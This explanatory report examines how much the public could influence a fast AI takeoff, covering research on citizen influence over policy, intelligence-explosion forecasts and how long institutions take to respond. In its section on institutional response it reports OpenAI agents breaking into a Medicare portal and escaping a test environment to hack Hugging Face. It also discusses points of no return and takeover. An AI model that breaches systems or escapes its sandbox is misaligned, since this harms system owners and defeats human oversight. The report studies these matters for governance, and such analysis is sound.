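# Public influence over outcomes under a fast AI takeoff

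## What public influence is and how strong it is in ordinary times

Public influence over an AI takeoff is the degree to which people outside the leading AI companies can change how the arrival of very powerful AI turns out. Suppose a company builds AI good enough to do the company's own research. That AI improves its successors faster than the human staff could, and within a year the company has a system that outthinks the best people in nearly every field. Voters, legislators, judges, mayors and most of the world's governments took no part in that year's technical decisions. Public influence in this case is how much any of them could have changed the result.

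The public here means everyone who neither runs nor works for a leading AI developer, acting alone or through institutions. Non-developer institutions are those that do not build the most capable AI, including legislatures, courts, unions, universities, local governments and most national governments. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The takeoff is the transition from AI that can automate AI research to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts about a year or less, though older writing often used the phrase only for takeoffs of minutes, hours or days. The usual reason to expect a fast takeoff is an intelligence explosion, in which AI doing the AI research speeds up progress so sharply that years of advances happen in months or less.

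The timeline is the time from now until a takeoff begins, which is separate from how long the takeoff lasts. If AI able to automate AI research arrived in January 2030 and superintelligence in October 2030, then in January 2027 the timeline would be three years and the takeoff would last nine months. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law and put it into force would have enough time if it started in January 2027, but not if it waited for the takeoff to begin. Forecasters disagree about both the timeline and the length of the takeoff.

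### Influence, a say and leverage

The public influences an outcome if the outcome would have been different had the public wanted something else. Getting what it wants is not enough to show influence. Suppose a government restricts exports of advanced AI because its generals ask for it, and two thirds of voters happen to approve. The restriction would have come without their approval, so they had no influence over it. In his work on American democracy, the political scientist Martin Gilens likewise distinguishes a group's influence over policy from mere agreement between policy and the group's wishes (*The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, 2015). A group that has only agreement depends on decision-makers continuing to want the same things it does.

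People can have a say without having leverage, which is the ability to get decision-makers to change course by harming their interests or withholding something they need. A city council has a say when it passes a resolution against a data centre, and it also has leverage if the company needs the council's permit to build. Workers have leverage as long as employers need their labour, but AI able to do the work would put that need in doubt. A vote is both a say and a form of leverage over politicians who want to stay in office, but it gives voters leverage over an AI company only if those politicians have some power over the company.

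The public might influence whether and when anyone builds superintelligence, or what the owners use it for and who gains. A parliament too slow to delay a takeoff could perhaps still tax the proceeds or forbid the police to use the system. But that depends on the people who control the system continuing to obey the law, and a parliament may find it hard to compel anyone who commands a superintelligence. The public therefore takes a considerable risk if it gives up on influencing whether and when superintelligence is built and counts on influencing how it is used and who gains.

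### The point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the date to plan around is the point of no return, when a group loses the ability to change where things are heading. This may come years before an AI, or a small group that controls one, is visibly in charge. Kokotajlo was writing for people who work on reducing AI risk, but the reasoning applies to any group.

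In one of his examples, a superhuman AI's makers still keep it confined, but nobody knows how to make it pursue the goals they intend. Rivals are about to finish their own versions, and there isn't time to talk them out of it. Conquest might still be years away, but the people worried about it can no longer change the outcome. In another example, weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow down. In a third, AI is unimpressive except at persuasion, but it has damaged public debate so badly that no government will take the risk seriously. The last two examples are political failures that don't require a fast takeoff, so the public could lose its influence on a slow path too.

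Kokotajlo allows that influence may decline over several years rather than vanish in a day, and that the decline may already have begun. A commenter on the essay argued that a point of no return exists only relative to some means of intervening. If only a net of limited strength can stop a falling ball, the point of no return is the moment at which the ball would break the net, and a stronger net makes that moment later. The commenter also doubted that influence would ever run out on an identifiable date in practice. Kokotajlo agreed with the main point and replied that the essay had tied the idea to a particular "we" from the start.

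The objection is helpful in the public's case, because the public is many groups with very different means of intervening. In the takeoff that runs from January to October 2030, a legislature that needs two years to bring a law into force must begin by October 2028 to have it in force by the end, so its point of no return falls fifteen months before the takeoff starts. A court able to halt a project within a week could still act until about a week before the end, as long as somebody had brought it a case and the company complied.

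### How much influence citizens have in ordinary politics

The public's influence in ordinary times is the baseline for measuring any loss during a takeoff, and it is lower and less certain than civics lessons suggest. The best-known estimate for the United States comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 questions from national surveys held between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured or opposed a proposed policy change. For each question, they estimated support at the 50th and 90th percentiles of income, recorded the positions of prominent interest groups, and checked whether the change happened within four years of the survey.

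Gilens and Page then ran a regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with the outcome when the other factors are held fixed. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, reprints the main result. Taken one at a time, middle-income support, affluent support and interest-group alignment all predicted policy, with coefficients of 0.64, 0.81 and 0.59. With all three in the same model, the coefficients were 0.76 for affluent support, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for middle-income support, the last not distinguishable from zero. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence". Journalists went further and called the country an oligarchy.

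A decade of argument has followed, much of it about the fact that middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same things. Across the survey questions, the correlation between the two groups' support is 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell University, argued that the middle can therefore get the priorities it wants even from a politician who listens only to the affluent. Suppose support for both school funding and a higher minimum wage is twelve points higher in the middle than among the affluent, but both groups put schools first. The politician will also put schools first. Enns calls this coincidental representation. It explains why middle-income voters don't revolt, but Gilens's distinction still holds, because a group can get what it wants without influencing the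 outcome. In *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns agreed that democracy by coincidence can be a worry, but disputed how much the middle was losing by it.

Simple counts suggest that the middle was not losing much. *When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, looked at whether a majority of each group supported each of the same 1,779 policies. Majorities of the middle and the affluent agreed on 89.6% of them. In the 185 cases where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle 87, or 53% against 47%, a gap that chance could easily produce. Over 22 years, that is about one extra win for the affluent every other year. The affluent had a larger advantage in getting changes passed. Changes that the affluent wanted and the middle did not passed 37% of the time, compared with 26% for changes that only the middle wanted. These counts are hard to reconcile with the claim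 that the public always loses. But a group may have got what it wanted for reasons other than its own influence, such as a lobby that happened to be on the same side.

The statistical dispute is harder to settle. Bashir argued that when two predictors are so closely correlated, the regression can attribute one's effect to the other. He simulated data in which middle-income citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4, and the method still estimated it as near zero in more than 20% of trials. That simulation deserves little weight because it kept only about one in twenty of the datasets it generated, and those had an unusually weak link between citizens' views and policy. Without that filter, and without converting the outcome to a yes or no, fewer than 1% of trials produce near-zero estimates. Bashir's stronger point is that the whole model accounts for only about 7% of the variation in which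 policies passed, so most of what decides policy lies outside it.

A more damaging criticism came in May 2026. In earlier work Gilens had looked only at policies on which support among rich and poor differed by more than ten percentage points, which seems the natural way to test whose preferences policy follows. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, found that this restriction produces Simpson's paradox, where a trend that holds within each of two sets of data disappears when the sets are pooled. Among policies that the affluent liked more than the poor did, those with higher support from the poor were more likely to pass. The same was true among policies that the poor liked more. But the policies that the affluent liked more passed more often overall, and because only policies with large gaps were included, these had rather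 low support among the poor. The pooled data therefore show a flat relationship between support among the poor and the chance of passage.

To test this, Enns simulated a country in which rich and poor had exactly equal influence and applied Gilens's method to it. The method returned −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, close to the 0.02 and 0.46 Gilens found in the real data. So the method would have shown a powerless majority even if the majority had equal influence.

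This does not prove that the majority has power. When Enns simulated policy that followed the affluent alone, his corrected method still showed a link between policy and the preferences of the poor. The income groups' preferences are too similar for anyone to tell from these surveys which group policymakers follow. Separately, he doubts the 2014 regression because its results depend on how much survey error the income groups are assumed to share. He finds that policy tracks the preferences of the public as a whole at least as closely as it tracks the positions of business lobbies, which are nearly unrelated to the public's. This finding is much more encouraging for the public than the 2014 paper's, but it is still a correlation, and the public as a whole includes the affluent.

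The surveys also don't reach the very rich, the people one would most like to know about. A family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the income of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. In a blog exchange with Enns, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires...”* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman doubted that the political conclusion had changed much, since influence surely increases a lot between the 90th percentile and the 100th. Enns agreed that it increases, and said only that nobody should infer this from data about people who are merely comfortable.

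Research beyond this one dataset points the same way but doesn't settle the question. Elkjær and Klitgaard's *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* gathered 1,163 estimates from 25 studies and found that political outcomes reflect the preferences of the rich better than those of others, though results vary considerably between studies and between models. Some of the variation may come from differences in who governs. The Niskanen Center's *Which groups win policy under each party?*, an interview about newer American research, reports that whose opinions prevail depends on the party in power.

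A fast takeoff would therefore reduce public influence that is already partial and whose size is disputed. Some of what protects ordinary citizens now would also work less well in a takeoff. The correlation of 0.94 is between the wishes of median earners and those of people like the Bakersfield teachers. It doesn't show that the few executives and officials who would make the decisions in a takeoff want what the public wants. If their wishes differ, the public could no longer get what it wants by coincidence and would have to rely on influence.

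Of the 87 disagreements that middle-income Americans won in the count by Branham and colleagues, 67 were won because a proposal failed. American institutions make it easy to stop a bill, but a company's research programme continues unless somebody passes a measure to stop it. The public does worst at getting measures passed. Bashir found that even changes favoured by at least 80% of middle-income Americans were adopted within four years only 47% of the time.

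## How fast forecasters expect AI to advance

Gilens and Page checked whether each proposed policy passed within four years. A ten-year takeoff would leave time for two such periods, but a nine-month takeoff would end before most proposals had made much progress. How much ordinary politics could matter therefore depends heavily on how long a takeoff lasts. Forecasters disagree about that, partly because they measure different things.

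### How forecasters measure takeoff speed

Older definitions of a fast takeoff were based on how long it would last. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as one lasting "minutes, hours, or days", and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 of "weeks or less". *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes both as canonical definitions. Bostrom classed takeoffs lasting months or years as moderate, which would include the nine-month takeoff that people now call fast.

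In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining takeoff speed by economic growth instead. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes more than twenty years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would mean faster growth than the world economy has ever seen. People outside the companies could see such growth in official statistics, but they could not use those statistics to detect a takeoff that happened inside a developer before its products reached the market.

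In 2023, Tom Davidson, a researcher now at the think tank Forethought, suggested measuring takeoff speed as the time between AI that could perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could perform all of them. This measure tracks what AI can do rather than what businesses already use it for.

Most current forecasts estimate the time between named milestones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, uses three. The first is the Automated Coder, AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. The second is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the third is superintelligence. The starting point greatly affects how long a takeoff looks. A takeoff timed from the Automated Coder will look longer than one timed from the full automation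 of AI research, because AI that can write all the code may still be poor at deciding which experiments to run.

### When AI research speeds itself up

The argument for a fast takeoff rests on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) is the fullest recent account. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper concentrates on a software-driven intelligence explosion, which comes from better algorithms, data and methods on existing chips. Building chip factories takes years, but a developer can use better software for research almost at once.

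Let A be the level of AI software and L the amount of research labour. The standard assumption, borrowed from the economics of innovation, is

growth rate of A = constant × L^λ × A^(−β).

The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. A lower λ means that researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the pace of progress for the same number of researchers.

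While humans do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation, L consists of AI systems running on the company's chips. If software improves so that each AI researcher needs half as much computing power, the same chips run twice as many of them, so L grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β).

The growth rate now rises as A rises, provided λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β measures the returns to research effort. When r is 1, progress stays exponential, and when r is below 1, it gradually slows.

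Chan and colleagues take their values of r from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 31%, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Training efficiency currently doubles about every 4.5 months through software alone. If the doublings speed up from that rate, the first nine would take about 17 months, compared with about three and a half years at today's pace. By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

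The timing of the tenfold speed-up is sensitive to r. With β left at 1.01, an r of 1.2 delays it to about 31 months, and an r of 1.9 brings it forward to about 9 months. The 90% credible intervals for r in the three subfields are wider than that range, running from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values at which progress would slow down.

The average λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, and Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the things that hold research back. The high λ doesn't overturn the result, because the ratio matters more than either exponent alone. If r stays the same and λ is 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

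The paper's supplement lists further weaknesses. The calculation ignores limits on computing power and data, and it assumes that research labour rises in proportion to software quality. That assumption is reasonable when better software lets the same hardware run more copies of the same AI. But Ho and Whitfill's estimates concern training efficiency, where better software means a more capable AI, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in capability is worth. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour by the number of people publishing papers in a field. Their data come from years when companies were rapidly adding chips, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from hardware, which would make r too high.

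Other omissions suggest that change could be faster. Most estimates of r leave out the large improvements made after a model's initial training. The 17-month calculation also starts from today's pace, even though full automation would suddenly add an enormous workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, assuming that an expert-level AI needed about as much computing power as current models. Leading developers employ thousands. If those AI researchers had enough chips left over for their experiments, the first doubling could take much less than 4.5 months.

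### Dates from the AI Futures Project

Chan and colleagues estimate what would happen after full automation. The AI Futures Project also forecasts when automation will arrive, and it published a revised model in August 2026. The simplest version of the model starts from how much AI multiplies the speed of software engineers at the leading developers. It subtracts 1, which represents their speed without AI, so a doubling of speed gives an excess of 1. It assumes that this excess grows exponentially until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder.

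Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the present speed-up is 2x, that the amount above 1x doubles every 5 months, and that the speed-up will be 20x at the Automated Coder milestone. The amount above 1x therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the milestone would be reached in the spring of 2028.

All three inputs are uncertain. Kokotajlo thinks the present speed-up could be as low as 1.04x, the bottom of the range in a study of programmers, though the researchers thought their results were biased downwards. From there, the excess over 1x would have to double almost nine times, which would take nearly four years. Anthropic staff put the speed-up at 4x in an April 2026 survey, up from 1.25x seven months earlier. Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but the trend would be wrong only if their overestimate were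 also growing.

The full model also uses two other indicators, developers' revenue and the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. For Kokotajlo, all three gave nearly the same date, which made him more confident. But the forecasters chose the inputs themselves and conceded that they might unconsciously have favoured values that fitted their existing views. They also compared events with AI 2027, their 2025 scenario of a takeoff, and judged that the world was moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

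The most important revision to the takeoff forecast was to include retraining time. In earlier versions, a better algorithm took effect immediately, but in reality a developer first has to train a new model with it. Simulating the training runs made very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have missed other similar delays.

The three forecasters then adjusted the model's takeoff in different ways:

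| Forecaster | Adjustment to the model's takeoff |
|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Largely accepts the model |
| Eli Lifland | Makes it faster, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips and in automating the wider economy |
| Brendan Halstead | Caps each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years or not at all, with equal probability, and gives a quarter of them a minimum of six months |

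Halstead's limits apply to the time between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts, so superintelligence would come later. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for expert-level AI was less than two and a half years away. Compared with the 21 months to an Automated Coder, this suggests a gap of about a year or less between the two. Halstead is the least sure of the timeline, giving a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

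All of these forecasts now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Before August, only some of the group had allowed for government intervention. They agreed to leave it out because they thought the technical forecast was more informative on its own.

The forecasts are deliberately conditional on the public not slowing AI down, which is easy to forget when repeating the dates. If a legislature halted large training runs in 2027 and no Automated Coder appeared until 2035, the forecast would not have been wrong, because its condition would not have been met. For the same reason, the dates are not evidence that the public will fail to slow AI down. They give the time available if nobody acts, which is the right number to compare with how long a court or parliament needs. Because the model includes computing power, the group can also use it to estimate how much a given restriction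 on chips would delay AI progress.

### What measurements in 2026 show

Several measurements in the autumn of 2026 tested whether AI research was speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours, measured on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. If that rate continued, the horizon would pass a month of full-time work in the second half of 2027.

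METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement, and they did worse. Its researchers asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's earlier analysis *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives a likely reason. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found that AI progress sped up on several measures in 2024, when developers began using reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before answering. This training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, so progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

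OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) draws on the daily work of the company's researchers to estimate how often agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, finished research tasks without help. Their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

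These numbers are far below METR's. An agent that fails more than half of its two-to-four-hour assignments has a practical time horizon of a few hours, not 27. The writer Ramez Naam emphasizes this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that tests with clear right answers select for tidy problems, and that data from OpenAI and Google, which cover messier work, show slower growth. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle grew far more slowly from June to October than either AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's results implied.

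His point about the level is persuasive, but the one about growth is less so, because OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. As agents improve, people give them harder tasks, and the success rate understates the improvement. OpenAI warned that the mix of tasks may have changed, as the Russian technology site iXBT noted in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

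Whether agents finish tasks matters less for a takeoff than whether research as a whole goes faster. On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models on a broad index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the change. Its best guess was that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of it, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI's contribution to building better AI.)

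This is the strongest evidence so far that the feedback loop has begun to work, and it surprised people who follow the subject closely. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. But Anthropic redacted much of the reasoning behind the 80%, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing, so readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. The acceleration is also clear only when the count includes models Anthropic has not released.

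OpenAI's progress appears to have sped up much less than Anthropic's. According to iXBT, OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch estimates that the field has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about a sixth faster, compared with nearly double at Anthropic. OpenAI may be getting less from its agents, or the difference may come from which models each index includes.

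A twofold speed-up is also far short of an intelligence explosion. Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's progress only doubled. Some of the difference is probably exaggeration, and some may reflect a general limit on automation, since making half of a job instantaneous only doubles the speed of the whole job.

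### Chips, experiments and the tasks left to people

Much of the case for slower change is that even if AI labour became abundant, other inputs would stay scarce and limit progress. For example, research requires experiments that run on chips. If a developer suddenly had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that the answer depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily a developer can replace computing power with labour. When σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for missing chips, for instance by designing smaller experiments or choosing them better. An intelligence explosion is then possible if the returns to research are high enough. When σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips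 limits research effort however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. In that case, human researchers alone would already have been enough to cause the acceleration.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily computing power and labour can replace each other, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing power became cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought much more of it per employee. This implies a σ of 2.58, so the two look like good substitutes. But bigger models need bigger experiments, and when Whitfill and Wu counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, they got a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate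 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two results lead to opposite forecasts, and 27 yearly observations of four companies are not enough to tell which is right. The pessimistic estimate depends most on the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a ratio from one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, but the second model depends on that number varying. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong.

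The pace of AI progress then depends on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. Researchers already predict some properties of large models from much smaller ones, and Chan and colleagues think that AI researchers might find better ways to do this. There is no data yet on how much better these predictions could get.

Evidence from 2026 leans slightly against a hard limit, at least so far. METR did not see significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, though Anthropic redacted the analysis. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). But OpenAI's chip supply was also growing. If a company doubles its research pace while buying more chips, that is weak evidence that it could go ten times as fast with a fixed number. OpenAI expects computing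 power to become a tighter constraint as other obstacles diminish.

Tasks that AI cannot do may also limit how much research speeds up. If AI performed 90% of research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research could go at most ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this limit by separating two kinds of software progress. Efficiency gains let a developer run more copies of the same AI, which helps little with work that only humans can do, while capability gains reduce the share of such work. Modelling an intelligence explosion purely as an increase in the number of AI researchers, as in the derivation of r, therefore means assuming that none of the research still requires humans.

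*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds that chips for training models and chips for running AI researchers could run short independently. Chan and colleagues conclude from that work that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. They also expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace beyond 2028. Developers can replace internet text with data that AI generates and checks itself, which works well for programming but much less well for biology.

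### The time each round takes

Even with unlimited researchers, an AI cannot help build its successor until its own training is finished. The philosopher Toby Ord centres his analysis on this delay in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He points out that the usual equations treat improvement as continuous, and so predict that capability heads towards infinity at a definite date once r exceeds 1. (Ord defines r as 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 exactly when λ/β does.) AI actually improves in steps, and Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time.

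If each generation of AI takes three months, only four generations fit into a year, and four finite improvements add up to a finite total. Progress can still accelerate enormously, but it cannot become infinite by a fixed date unless generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the first generation took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could shrink like that indefinitely. Improving the programs that surround a model can take seconds, but designing a better initial training run takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

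He therefore expects an explosion to come in phases. First, AI takes over more of the research and shortens each generation, so the growth rate rises. Once research runs at machine speed, the growth rate levels off at a much higher level. Later, progress slows as it approaches a limit, which might be well below the highest intelligence physically possible.

Chan and colleagues note that training runs can currently take three months or more, although developers can also improve an existing model between full runs. Anthropic recently finished training three internal models, one in July, one in August to September and one in September to October, according to The Indian Express. The finishing dates are weeks apart, but these gaps may be shorter than a full generation because companies can train models in parallel.

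Ord's argument counts strongly against a takeoff lasting minutes or hours, but hardly at all against one lasting a year. Ord warns that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade. Twenty years' worth of AI development would then take place in the two years a legislature might need to pass a law.

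He also doubts that anyone could reliably recognise an explosion from its early stages. If an index of capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be accelerating, but no one could tell from those three figures how far it would go. METR's time horizon is a poor guide too, because it could rise without limit if models became perfectly reliable at a narrow range of tasks but remained worse than people at others.

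### Laboratories, judgement and adoption

A superintelligence would still have to wait for physical events, such as cells dividing or drug trials that take years. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, simulated agents that search for discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. More intelligent agents pick better hypotheses, but each test takes the same time for every agent. His main comparison is between an agent that finds the best available hypothesis 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time and otherwise guesses. The first can never be more than nine times as fast, and in the simulations it was between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast. When tests took 100 times as long, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4.

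The ceiling follows from how Luuk set up the comparison. His agents cannot run a thousand tests at once, invent a quicker test or replace a test with a calculation, and a superintelligence might do all of these. His broader point still holds, because some physical processes can't be sped up much. But he is arguing against takeoffs of minutes to a couple of weeks that require new physical technology, and he accepts that purely digital work is largely exempt from the limit. AI research is mostly digital, so physical delays are more likely to postpone the effects of superintelligence on medicine or industry than to prevent a fast takeoff. In one of his digital simulations, adding steps that required authorisation cut the smarter agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8, so deliberate delays can limit a smarter agent even where there are no physical ones.

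The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that there will be a fast takeoff. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they benefit much from a new technology. On this view, ordinary politics would continue for a long time.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a 2026 experiment that tested whether AI could do the kind of research a takeoff requires. The researchers took the research questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave them to leading agents, along with thousands of dollars' worth of resources and six days to work. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' attempts and firmly rejected both. The agents had suggested some directions that impressed the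 reviewers, but dropped them because of poor or made-up data. When the agents found problems while reviewing their own work, they added caveats instead of changing course. Both attempts ended with more than half of the budget unspent.

There were only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the failures match METR's results on judgement, and OpenAI's staff report similar weaknesses. According to iXBT, OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the central ideas behind its latest models, although some of those working on initial training had developed ideas together with an agent. One said they had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long. However, Chan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI was better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed.

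If judgement stays hard to automate, people will remain the slowest part of AI research and a fast takeoff becomes much less likely. The argument that adoption will be slow has less force against a takeoff itself. Hospitals and government offices may need decades to reorganise around AI, but a developer that uses AI to do its own research can build the next model without waiting for them.

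## How long public institutions take to respond

A government that wants to change what an AI developer is doing has to find out about the work, decide what to do and enforce the decision. Australia went through the early part of this process in 2026. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says it learned of the breach in August (TimesLIVE, *Australia steps up response to AI*, 2026). It told the authorities on 10 September (The Insider, *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*). At that point ministers hoped to introduce a bill by the end of the year. In November the government announced a new regulator and heavy penalties (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*), but the bill will not reach parliament until 2027 (ČT24, *Austrálie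 zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*).

A public response has four steps. Somebody outside the developer has to detect the problem, and enough citizens and officials have to pay attention to it. A legislature, court or minister then has to make a binding decision, and somebody has to enforce it. The response time is the time from the first public evidence of a problem to an enforced change in what developers do.

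Another OpenAI incident shows that some steps can take much longer than others. On 21 July 2026 the company announced that an agent had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI tools. Detection took no time, because OpenAI reported the hack itself. Two days later members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, one of several listed in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and sued on 16 November, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). The suit came 118 days after the announcement, even though it relied on an existing law against unfair business practices. It asks a judge to order changes at OpenAI, but there is no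 binding decision yet.

### When a response comes in time

The public can influence a takeoff through its institutions only if

D + A + B + E < W + P.

D, A, B and E are the times taken by detection, attention, the binding decision and enforcement. W is the warning, meaning the time between the first public evidence and the start of the takeoff. P is the part of the takeoff that comes before the point of no return, which here means the last moment at which an enforced rule would still change the outcome. (The October 2028 deadline in the earlier example was the latest date for a legislature to start work, so it already allowed for the two years the legislature needed.)

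W and P can each be negative. If a company hides the first two months of a takeoff, W is minus two months. Australia lost about three months this way between the breach and OpenAI's report. P is negative if the point of no return comes before the takeoff, as it could in Kokotajlo's example of AI systems that have become too profitable to slow down.

The steps can also overlap. Legislators can draft a bill while investigators are still gathering facts, so each term on the left should count only the time its step adds. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee influence, since a rule can arrive in time and still be too weak to change the outcome.

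### How long AI laws have taken

The European Union's AI Act is the slowest of the main examples. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records that the European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021. National governments agreed their position in December 2022 and reached a deal with the European Parliament a year later. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than 39 months after the proposal.

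Even then, developers of general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT had no duties under the EU AI Act for another year. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* puts the start of enforcement against them at 2 August 2026, 63 months after the proposal. According to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission used the year between the start of these duties and the start of enforcement to build up staff and procedures. It can now fine developers or have a model withdrawn from the market, but it intends to start with technical discussions and use these powers only if those fail.

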